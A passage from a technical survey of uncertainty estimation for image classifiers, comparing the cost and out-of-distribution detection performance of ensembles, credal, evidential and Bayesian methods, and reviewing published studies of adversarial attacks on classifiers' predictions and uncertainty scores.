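To reduce overlap with CIFAR-10, Ray kept only the CIFAR-100 classes without a close counterpart there, such as flowers and household items. This excludes bears and foxes, which resemble CIFAR-10's dogs and cats. The filtering makes contamination less likely but also removes some of the hardest near-OOD images, so Ray's results are not comparable with the CIFAR-100 results in *probly*.

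### Training and inference cost

The methods with the highest AUROC in *probly* are also among those that require the most compute. On CIFAR-10, a single network took about 30 minutes to train and an ensemble-based method took about five hours. The number of forward passes per test image also varies widely between methods.

| Method | Networks to train | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, evidential or posterior network, DDU | 1 | 1 |
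| MC dropout, variational BNN | 1 | 100 |
| Deep ensemble, credal wrapper, credal ensembling, relative-likelihood ensemble | 10 | 10 |
| Credal BNN | 10 | 200 |

Someone who already has a deep ensemble can add the credal wrapper without further training. The case for the wrapper is weaker for someone starting with one network. On ImageNet, training ten networks and applying the wrapper raised AUROC over the plain network by 0.023 on near-OOD images and 0.049 on far-OOD images. Temperature scaling achieved about half of each gain with no additional networks.

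MC dropout and the variational BNN train faster than the ensemble, but they need ten times as many forward passes and have a lower AUROC in every column. The evidential classifier needs little compute for training or inference, but a plain network needs just as little for inference and did better in this benchmark.

CreWare comes closest to combining good detection with little computation. In its developers' tests, it trained in about a tenth of the time taken by ensemble-based credal methods and less than a twentieth of the time taken by the credal BNN. But it must store the training images' features (45,000 vectors of 512 numbers for CIFAR-10) and compare each test image with them. Replacing the stored vectors with as few as 1,000 cluster centres left AUROC largely unchanged.

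Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to practitioners who need one method for several tasks, and DDU to those who can train only one network. The CIFAR-10 results support the DDU recommendation. On ImageNet, however, the Laplace approximation is a better choice for OOD detection. It also needs only one trained network, and it beat DDU by 0.104 on near-OOD images and 0.023 on far-OOD images.

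## Experiments that change only the uncertainty score

Benchmarks that compare whole methods change the training, the networks and the uncertainty score together, so a higher AUROC can come from any of them. In a stricter design, researchers train the networks once, save their predictions for every test image, and compute several uncertainty scores from those predictions. Accuracy is then the same for every score, so any difference in AUROC comes from the score.

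In the largest experiment of this kind, Wang and colleagues compare set-based and distribution-based representations of the same collections of predictions. The distribution-based representation gives every prediction equal weight, as mutual information (MI) does. The set-based representation keeps only the lowest and highest probability for each class, as the credal wrapper does.

### Six scores on the same predictions

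The predictions came from six kinds of model, each of which Wang and colleagues trained ten times on each dataset. The first three were a deep ensemble of five networks, a variational Bayesian neural network (BNN) with ten draws, and MC dropout, also with ten draws. The other three were variants of the ensemble that use fewer resources, with four members each. In a batch ensemble, the members share one weight matrix per layer and each rescales it differently. A masked ensemble gives each member a fixed pattern of active units, and a packed ensemble runs several small networks side by side inside a larger one.

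From the sets they computed the entropy difference, the generalized Hartley measure (GH) and maximum mean imprecision. From the equally weighted predictions they computed MI and two other scores. Label-wise variance adds up the variance of the members' probabilities over the classes:

$$\sum_{k} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_{m,k} - \bar p_k)^2$$

The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability would have to move to make all the members agree on one vector $q$, where $q$ is the vector that makes the total smallest:

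$$\min_{q} \ \frac{1}{2} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{k} |p_{m,k} - q_k|$$

In the earlier example of ten members, nine output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and one outputs (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The best $q$ is the vector shared by the nine, so only the tenth member contributes and the distance is 0.85. With an even split, the distance rises to 4.25, whereas GH is 0.85 in both cases. If the split stays nine to one but the members become less confident, the distance falls by about half, from 0.85 to 0.40, while MI and label-wise variance fall by more than three quarters.

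For each kind of model, Wang and colleagues compared every pair of scores with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level. The test ranks the differences between two scores across ten runs by size and checks whether those favouring one score dominate. A score can lose the four runs with the smallest differences and still count as significantly better. Even a small lead can be significant if it is consistent across runs. Each score is compared with five others for each of six kinds of model, so it can win at most 30 comparisons on a pair of datasets.

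### Out-of-distribution results

Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), SVHN (house numbers) and SeaShip, a set of ship photographs in six classes such as ore carriers and fishing boats. SeaShip has two out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, one of ships from other image collections and one of SeaShip photographs with added noise, frost, fog, raindrops or altered contrast. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six kinds of model and ten runs.

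| Training data, OOD data | MI | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein distance | Entropy difference | GH | Maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.766 | 0.769 | 0.817 | 0.780 | 0.830 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.863 |
| SeaShip, other ships | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.886 | 0.877 |
| SeaShip, corrupted ships | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.793 | 0.856 | 0.846 |
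| Fashion-MNIST, SVHN | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.927 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.931 | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| SVHN, Fashion-MNIST | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.967 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.981 | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.902 | 0.885 | 0.908 | 0.896 |

GH has the highest AUROC in seven of the eight tests and beats MI in all eight. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it wins all 30 comparisons. But the entropy difference, which measures the same credal sets, loses all 30 comparisons on both ship tests. So whether credal sets help depends on how one measures them.

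On SVHN, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. MC dropout had the lowest AUROC of the six models when scored by MI, at 0.729. Scored by GH, it reached 0.807, better than the deep ensemble scored by MI (0.782). On the ship images, the choice of model mattered more. With GH as the score, AUROC on ships from other collections ranged from 0.752 for the variational BNN to 0.940 for the packed ensemble, a spread about five times that between the six average scores.

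These networks were weak detectors compared with those in the other experiments. The deep ensemble reached 0.782, compared with 0.896 in the credal wrapper experiments and 0.948 in the CreDRO experiments, which used the same training data, OOD images and uncertainty score. GH may offer less improvement with a better ensemble. For networks trained on house numbers, where MI already reached 0.97, GH added only 0.004.

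### Why selective prediction separates the scores less

Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on selective prediction, where the classifier abstains on its most uncertain inputs. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected. On CIFAR-10 the six scores lay between 0.976 and 0.982, a range of 0.006, compared with a range of 0.065 in the SVHN test.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why different uncertainty scores produce similar areas under the accuracy-rejection curve. First, all the scores use the same predictions, so they can change the area only by rejecting different images, and they often reject nearly the same ones. Second, accuracy is already high before any rejection. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, random rejection gives an area of 0.95 and perfect rejection gives 0.999, so the areas for all useful scores fall within a range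 of about 0.05. The range for AUROC is about ten times as wide, from 0.5 to 1.

The gaps were small but consistent. The Wasserstein distance was best or tied for best in all six selective-prediction tests, and the entropy difference was worst in all six. For the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, an area of 0.9845 for the Wasserstein distance counted as significantly better than 0.9843 for GH. A difference of 0.0002 is too small to matter when choosing a classifier, but the results show that GH is not the best score for every task.

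### The shared networks in *probly*

In a second comparison, from the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues' credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as their deep ensemble, so the two methods differ only in the uncertainty score. Replacing MI with the entropy difference raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.783 to 0.800 on ImageNet. It also improved detection of far-OOD images.

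Better networks cannot explain the wrapper's lead. The shape of the set also seems to matter little. Credal ensembling, which uses the tighter convex hull of the predictions, scored within 0.003 of the wrapper on near-OOD and far-OOD images for both datasets.

The entropy difference outperforms MI in every comparison in *probly*. In the eight tests by Wang and colleagues, it outperforms MI in the four where the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 or clothing, and does worse in the four where they were trained on ships or house numbers.

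### When the entropy difference beats MI

The formulas partly explain this result. The entropy difference depends only on the extremes of the members' predictions, so unlike MI it does not shrink when one member disagrees instead of several. If a typical OOD image makes only one or two members confidently predict another class, the entropy difference retains more of that disagreement than MI does.

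Its weakness is that entropy changes quickly when a prediction is nearly certain and slowly when the class probabilities are nearly equal. For example, with two classes and two members, the members might give the first class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 on a familiar image, and 0.50 and 0.60 on an unfamiliar one.

| Probabilities of the first class | MI (bits) | Entropy difference (bits) | GH and Wasserstein distance |
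|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The members disagree more on the second image, and GH and the Wasserstein distance give it the higher score. MI scores the first image slightly higher. The entropy difference scores the first image about seven times as high as the second, although both members are nearly certain about the first image and agree on its class. The entropy difference should therefore work well when at least one member is confident about an OOD image and others disagree with it, and badly when all the members are unsure.

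CIFAR-10 and the ships may differ in this way, but this is conjecture. The unfamiliar ships are still ships, and fog or noise could leave every network uncertain between similar kinds of cargo vessel. A network trained on animals and vehicles might instead confidently assign a house number to one of its classes, and that class might vary between networks. Checking this would require each network's confidence on these images, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Hofman and colleagues report.

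Neither the size of the ensemble nor the kind of model determines which score works better. The entropy difference also beat MI on CIFAR-10 with only five networks. With each of the six kinds of model, the entropy difference did better on average for CIFAR-10, and MI did better for ships. The number of classes could contribute, since the entropy difference cannot exceed 2.58 bits with six classes, 3.32 bits with ten, or 9.97 bits with a thousand. But the entropy difference also did worse than MI for networks trained on house numbers, which have ten classes, as CIFAR-10 does.

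### An early warning about MI

Doubts about MI predate these comparisons. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD sets, including similar ImageNet classes, wildlife photographs, medical images and noise. They compared MI with the entropy of the averaged prediction, the average entropy of the members, and energy, which uses the logits. The table gives AUROC.

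| Score | Average of nine OOD sets | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Single network, energy | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.908 |
| Ensemble, MI | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 0.902 | 0.776 | 0.924 |

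On iNaturalist, mutual information from five networks did much worse than the entropy of a single network, with an FPR@95 of 90% compared with 59%. On the similar classes, the two scores performed almost equally.

Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure to the uncertainty of the individual members. Each network's prediction for an OOD image often has high entropy, and high-entropy predictions cannot differ much from each other, so MI stays low on the images that average entropy detects best. Among images with the same average entropy, they also found that MI was distributed similarly for in-distribution (ID) and most OOD images, so it added little information to average entropy.

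The exception was ImageNet-O, where MI did best. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the confident predictions typical of that dataset allowed more disagreement among the ensemble members.

If disagreement is such a poor signal, something else must explain the advantage of ensembles. Xia and Bouganis propose that each member is a detector by itself and that averaging the members' scores cancels their errors. Suppose one network gives an ID image an uncertainty score of 0.3 and two OOD images scores of 0.2 and 0.9, while another gives them 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Each network scores one of the OOD images below the ID image. The average scores are 0.3, 0.55 and 0.55, which put both OOD images above the ID image.

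They support this with Jensen's inequality. If each network's score is rescaled into a probability that the input is OOD, the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average log loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to AUROC, and the ensemble can still have a higher log loss than its best member. The inequality applies to any score, so averaging should also help scores that are better than entropy. Consistent with this, average energy had the highest overall AUROC in the table, although entropy did better on the similar classes.

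### Later evidence

Later work also found that averaging helps. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) averaged the members' logits or features and then applied an existing detector. They tested seven detectors, with up to ten networks on CIFAR-10 and up to five on ImageNet, and report better detection and less variation. Single networks were unreliable. With a detector called RankFeat, FPR@95 ranged from 47% to 85% across five networks that differed only in their random seed. The paper also includes a proof, but it is about the accuracy of linear classifiers when Gaussian data shift, so the experiments are the stronger support.

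The finding that MI can be worse than a single network is less general. In *probly*, the ensemble scored by MI slightly beat the plain network on near-OOD images for ImageNet and clearly beat it on far-OOD images (0.820 against 0.779). MI performed almost the same as in the 2022 experiment, with 0.815 on iNaturalist compared with 0.820, but the single networks differed. Those of Xia and Bouganis reached 0.896 on iNaturalist and 0.887 on textures with entropy, far above the plain network's far-OOD average in *probly*, which covers the same two sources. They were trained on 200 classes instead of 1,000 and with a different recipe, and either difference could explain the gap.

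A result on CIFAR-10 also supports the reason Xia and Bouganis give for MI's weakness. In Aldomà and colleagues' five-member ensemble, MI was not systematically higher on house numbers, but the entropy of the average prediction tended to be.

Other experiments favour MI. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that MI was more informative than entropy for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a model trained on CIFAR-100. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested a five-member ensemble on hospital records, with intensive-care patients as ID and newborns as OOD. MI reached 0.752 and the highest softmax probability reached 0.701. MI was practically tied with the other scores based on disagreement, which were the variance of the predictions (0.750) and a new score that splits uncertainty by class (0.753). These results come from one trained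 ensemble, with no repeated runs.

MI also does well against closely related scores. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives epistemic scores from different loss functions. Log loss gives MI, which was the best of these scores for OOD detection with ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and food photographs as training data. Hofman and colleagues repeated this kind of test on the networks in *probly*. They replaced MI with the scores for the Brier loss, which gives the label-wise variance, and for the zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers.

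| Deep ensemble in *probly* | MI | Label-wise variance | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.901 | 0.893 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.877 |
| ImageNet, NINCO | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.780 |
| ImageNet, textures | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.762 |

MI was the best score for almost every method and dataset. The zero-one score fails because it is zero whenever all members agree on the most probable class, which they do for most images, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues likewise found that MI beat label-wise variance in six of their eight tests.

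MI is therefore a weak baseline compared with certain other scores, but it is not the worst way to score an ensemble. GH and the Wasserstein distance beat it on small image datasets, and entropy often beats it when all the members make uncertain predictions on OOD images.

### How much of the advantage comes from sets

The Wasserstein distance uses the same predictions as GH but builds no credal set, so comparing the two shows how much of GH's advantage over MI comes from the sets. Over the eight tests by Wang and colleagues, GH averaged 0.022 above MI and the Wasserstein distance averaged 0.015 above it. A better distribution-based score could therefore provide about 70% of GH's lead, and the sets added roughly 0.006. The Wasserstein distance achieved 80% of the lead for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but none of it for house numbers against clothing, where it tied with MI.

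The entropy difference, the score that most credal papers use, performed slightly worse than MI on average. It beat MI on the same ensembles in the credal wrapper experiments, but the ensembles' plain entropy matched or beat it on both CIFAR-10 pairs. The reported advantages of credal sets over ensembles therefore depend heavily on using MI as the ensemble baseline. Sets keep a small advantage after correcting for that choice, at least on these datasets.

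It is unknown how much each factor contributes to the wrapper's lead in *probly*, because Hofman and colleagues don't report OOD detection results for either the Wasserstein distance or the entropy of the average prediction. Wang and colleagues compared six scores, but that entropy was not one of them, and they did not include a single network as a baseline. A much simpler score might therefore still work better than GH on the same predictions.

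GH is also impractical for ImageNet because it requires a sum over every subset of the classes. The Wasserstein distance avoids that sum and performed almost as well as GH, so it is a natural candidate for large problems, but neither group tested it on ImageNet.

This design cannot compare families of methods that output something other than a collection of predictions. Wang and colleagues left out evidential and random-set networks because no general procedure turns an ensemble's predictions into a Dirichlet distribution or a belief function. One could instead convert an evidential network's Dirichlet into probability intervals by drawing probability vectors from it and taking the lowest and highest values for each class, but the intervals would widen with more draws, so the result would depend on an arbitrary setting.

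Shen and colleagues swapped scores within one such network, scoring a posterior network by both MI and differential entropy. A random-set network could also be scored by credal width, GH and pignistic entropy on the same outputs. Such a test would find the best score for that network, but a comparison with an ensemble would still mix the effect of the score with the effects of training and accuracy.

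## Adversarial inputs

Most of the out-of-distribution (OOD) images in the earlier experiments come from datasets collected for another purpose, whereas an attacker makes an adversarial input for a particular classifier. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary image, guided by the gradient of some objective. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along that gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original, called the radius. A common radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

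### Attacks on the label and on the uncertainty

The objective determines the kind of attack. A label attack looks for a change $\delta$ that maximises the classification loss, and an uncertainty attack looks for one that changes the uncertainty score $u$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} u(x+\delta)$$

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, call the second kind an overconfidence attack because it makes the classifier's predictions look more certain. Maximising $u$ gives an underconfidence attack, which could make a doctor recheck scans that the classifier had read correctly. Neither attack needs to change the predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made networks more confident in their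 wrong predictions than in their right ones without changing their accuracy. The attack worked on softmax scores, deep ensembles and MC dropout, and one version required no knowledge of the target network.

A label attack can also lower uncertainty as a side effect, because it raises the probability of a wrong class. Mutual information (MI) offers limited protection because it can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, as Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. If an attack reduces that entropy to 0.05 bits, MI is at most 0.05 bits.

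A detector's performance against attackers who ignore it is a poor guide to its performance against attackers who target it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score that measures how stable a prediction is under small perturbations. Against an ordinary PGD attack with a radius of 4/255, the score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.80. Using the highest softmax probability as the score gave an AUROC of only 0.105, because the attack had made the classifier very confident in the wrong class. When the attacker also optimised for stability, the AUROC of the consistency score fell to 0.09, although the attack changed fewer labels.

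### Dirichlet models

An early paper on evidential classifiers, *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018), described them as more robust to attacks because they produce less evidence for adversarial inputs. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested this idea much more broadly. They attacked four Dirichlet models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets: a posterior network, a prior network, the 2018 evidential classifier, and a network that imitates an ensemble.

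The tests limited the total size of the change to each image (its Euclidean length) to radii from 0.1 to 4.0. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by about 2/255. The usual attack size, a uniform change of 8/255, has a length of 1.7, so the tests include both weaker and stronger attacks.

The table shows two of their tests on CIFAR-10, in which the detector uses differential entropy to separate attacked images from unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The first test uses CIFAR-10 images altered by a PGD label attack. The second uses images of house numbers altered by an uncertainty attack to look familiar. Results are given as the area under the precision-recall curve, where the chance level depends on the proportion of attacked images in the test.

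| Model | Attack detection, radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 4.0 | OOD detection, no attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 0.634 | 0.421 | 0.312 | 0.818 | 0.605 | 0.233 |
| Prior network | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.354 | 0.544 | 0.407 | 0.195 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.558 | 0.573 | 0.314 | 0.828 | 0.720 | 0.208 |
| Evidential (2018 loss) | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.425 | 0.803 | 0.582 | 0.346 |

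The first test uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so random scores give 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.31. At radius 4.0, the posterior network and the distilled ensemble come very close to 0.31. They therefore score almost every attacked image as more familiar than the clean ones, even though the attack did not target uncertainty. The evidential classifier does no better than chance at any radius, but its ranking is less reversed.

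In the OOD test, the prior network and the distilled ensemble fall to 0.154 under the strongest attack. If that is again the lowest possible score, random guessing would score about 0.28. At radius 0.5, the evidential classifier would then be slightly above chance and the other three below chance.

Weak attacks were easier to detect. The posterior network and the distilled ensemble did better against FGSM than against PGD, a stronger attack. On one tabular dataset, the posterior network detected large label attacks almost perfectly (0.990 at radius 4.0). Kopetzki and colleagues attribute this to its density model, which works better on tabular data than on images.

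They then trained the models on attacked or noisy inputs. Since such training could simply teach a model to resist the attack that tests it, they also used a check that involves no attack, called randomized smoothing. It works in three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image.
2. Have the detector label each copy as in-distribution (ID) or OOD, using a fixed threshold, and take the majority label.
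3. From the size of the majority, calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter that label.

With a noise level of 0.1 and ordinary training, the posterior network's label was both correct and guaranteed for 99.3% of the house numbers but only 23.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. The prior network showed the opposite pattern, with 3.7% for the house numbers and 83.2% for CIFAR-10. The evidential classifier was balanced, at 54.9% and 53.2%, but hardly better than chance. At a noise level of 0.5, the posterior network labelled every image as OOD, so its guaranteed label was wrong for all the CIFAR-10 images.

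These failures may partly reflect the noise, since it is somewhat reasonable for a network trained on clean photographs to treat a very noisy one as unfamiliar. Training on noisy copies helped, and at a noise level of 0.1 the evidential classifier's score rose to 92.9% on house numbers and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. No form of training made any of the models equally reliable on both datasets.

Kopetzki and colleagues also question whether a detector should flag adversarial inputs at all. A human would not notice the change, so the ideal classifier would give the correct label with its usual confidence. Training on label attacks brought the models closer to this ideal by raising their accuracy under attack, but it did not make them better at detecting attacks.

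### Later evidential repairs

In *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) agree that evidential classifiers make overconfident errors under attack. Their method, C-EDL, leaves the trained network unchanged. It transforms each input in several ways that should preserve its class, compares the resulting outputs, and raises the uncertainty if they conflict. Barker and colleagues report that with C-EDL the classifier accepted up to about 90% fewer adversarial inputs and up to about 55% fewer OOD inputs.

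Those are the best cases across several datasets and attacks. C-EDL also relies on predictions being less stable for attacked images than for clean ones, and the same kind of signal failed in the consistency example. An attacker who knows this could search for a change to the image that gives the same wrong answer under every transformation.

*AEGIS* (2026), a system for protecting camera-based classifiers, also uses an evidential network. The network's average entropy was 0.23 on clean images and higher under each of several attacks, including FGSM, PGD and altered patches. A few very high scores can raise an average, so this result does not show what share of attacks a threshold would catch.

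The most thorough recent test concerns adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, adapted it to evidential classifiers. For each training image, they search for the small change that most alters the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, and then penalise that alteration:

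$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D(\ln \alpha,\ \ln \alpha^{\mathrm{adv}})$$

The first term is an evidential loss on the clean image, $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of parameters, and $\beta$ is a weight. Working with logarithms limits changes to both the prediction and the total evidence. If no log parameter moves by more than 0.1, the sum of the parameters changes by at most about 10%, and no class probability changes by more than a factor of 1.22.

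The experiment compared the method with six other kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same large network for all of them. The test attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong label attacks, with a radius of 8/255. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the mean prediction, not vacuity. The metric was AUGRC, the share of all inputs that are both misclassified and accepted, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower values are better.

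AUGRC mixes accuracy with the quality of the ranking. For an error rate $e$ and an AUROC of $A$ for separating wrong predictions from right ones,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + e(1-e)(1-A)$$

The last column of the table lists $A$, calculated with this formula from the published results with basic data augmentation. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are two of the strongest competing methods.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | Implied AUROC for errors |
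|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.98 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.93 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.97 |

The evidential version has the lowest AUGRC and much better clean accuracy. It ranks errors better than TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, but about as well as ordinary adversarial training, so its advantage over the latter under attack comes from making fewer errors. The results also support Sournac and colleagues' warning that a method can improve accuracy under attack while its uncertainty becomes less useful.

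The evidential loss alone gave no protection. Without the alignment term, the average of clean and attacked accuracy fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. Keeping the alignment term but replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy gave an average of 69.6%, so the evidential loss contributed about two points. Replacing the attacks on the Dirichlet parameters with ordinary label attacks during training made little difference, and slightly lowered AUGRC, where lower is better. The comparison included no ensembles or Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), and AutoAttack does not target the uncertainty score.

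### Mutual information as an attack detector

The argument for MI is that adversarial images lie away from the natural images a network learned from, so different draws of the weights should give different predictions for them. Smith and Gal tested this with MC dropout on photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained the last layers of a pretrained network and ran 20 passes per image. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table gives AUROC for the weaker of two attack strengths.

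| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, MC dropout | MI, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Iterative | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Iterative with momentum | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Entropy did worse than chance throughout, while mutual information did better. Smith and Gal still did not consider dropout a convincing defence. When they mapped the uncertainty of a digit classifier, they found "holes" where the classifier confidently labelled meaningless images. A small ensemble of dropout networks filled some of these holes.

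*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the code behind the modest result for MI and found three errors. Statistics from each test batch leaked into the predictions, the noisy images were cropped incorrectly, and the attack code applied softmax twice. As a result, the network accepted the noisy images and rejected both the clean and the attacked ones, which made the detector look better than it was. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than random, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

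Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on four kinds of BNN: MC dropout, the variational BNN of Blundell and colleagues, FSVI, and a BNN sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which is practical only for small networks. The PGD attack took 40 steps to move the prediction away from the label, and a stronger version took another 40 to lower the predictive entropy. In a separate OOD test, the attacker altered only the OOD images, again to lower predictive entropy.

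The metric is the average accuracy on the remaining images as the detector rejects more and more of an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. If the classifier mislabels every attacked image, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one scores 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

| Method and training data | One-step label attack | PGD label attack | PGD on label and entropy | OOD test, no attack | OOD test, PGD on entropy |
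|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| Variational BNN, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| FSVI, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 80.5% | 15.2% |
| HMC, MNIST digits | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |

The one-step results look good partly because that attack leaves many labels correct. Under PGD, the images that the three approximate BNNs reject are mostly clean, whether or not the attack targets entropy. HMC still does better than random rejection on attacked digits, an exception that the paper's general conclusion omits. On clothing images it does not, scoring 47.7% against the label attack and 41.3% against the combined attack.

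The attacks in these tests targeted entropy, not mutual information (MI). However, MI cannot exceed entropy, so lowering entropy also lowers the maximum possible MI. If an attacker makes every sampled set of weights confidently predict the same class, both fall close to zero.

### Deep ensembles under attacks on their own score

Ledda and colleagues came closer to attacking MI. Their first attack minimised the variance of the predictions, which Smith and Gal show is the leading term in a series expansion of MI. Their second attack pushed all the predictions towards the class that was already most likely. They tested five-member deep ensembles and MC dropout on CIFAR-10 with 150 PGD steps and radii up to 8/255. They also tested DUQ, a single network that measures the distance between an image's features and the centre of the nearest class.

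The ensemble was the least robust. Its variance fell to around 0.000001 at the largest radius, compared with 0.0001 for MC dropout trained in the usual way, although the two had started at similar levels. One possible reason is that an ensemble's five networks are fixed, so the attacker can optimise against the same networks that will score the image. Dropout draws new random masks at test time, which the attacker cannot know in advance. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble would be harder to attack, but they did not test one.

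They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 CIFAR-100 images and attacked the CIFAR-100 images. Without an attack, all the methods rejected OOD images reasonably well. As the attack radius grew, the methods began to reject the CIFAR-10 images before the CIFAR-100 images. DUQ deteriorated even at small radii, though it did not fail completely at larger ones.

This study does not test an evidential classifier, and Kopetzki and colleagues tested Dirichlet models but no ensemble or BNN. The network that imitates an ensemble is only a partial substitute, because an attacker has to fool one network instead of several. The two studies also use different radii and metrics, so we cannot tell from them which family is harder to attack through its own score.

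### Random-set and credal classifiers

Manchingal and colleagues call the random-set neural network (RS-NN) remarkably robust to adversarial attacks. In their two example digits, both altered by FGSM, an ordinary network misclassified the digits with 99.0% and 96.7% confidence, while the RS-NN's confidence was 32.6% and 48.3%. Two examples are too few to establish a detection rate. That would require scores for many attacked and clean images, because a confidence threshold that flags these two digits might also reject many clean images.

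Their larger experiments measured accuracy, not detection. The table shows the results for a ten-step PGD label attack on CIFAR-10. They kept three baselines from their OOD tests (the plain network, the ensemble-like ENN and the Laplace-based LB-BNN) but left out the deep ensemble and FSVI.

| Classifier | No attack | Radius 0.005 | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-NN | 93.5% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
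| Plain network | 92.1% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 0% |
| ENN | 91.6% | 34.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| LB-BNN | 90.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The RS-NN loses a third of its accuracy at the smallest radius and then almost nothing more, even when the radius is ten times as large. Manchingal and colleagues explain that the loss and its gradient are exactly zero for many confident, correct predictions. With a zero gradient, the attack leaves the image unchanged. These images would account for the constant 60% accuracy, and nearly all the other correct predictions fail at the smallest radius.

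Feng and colleagues list vanishing gradients as a sign that an attack is not working properly. They had found the same symptom in BNN experiments by Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues, who reported 97% accuracy under PGD for HMC on MNIST. Accuracy was 2% after the attack was corrected. The RS-NN might hold up better, but the published test can't show this. A fairer test would use a loss whose gradient does not vanish, or images altered to fool a different network. The step size also limited the attack, since ten steps of 1/255 can move a colour value by at most 0.039, less than the allowed radius of 0.05.

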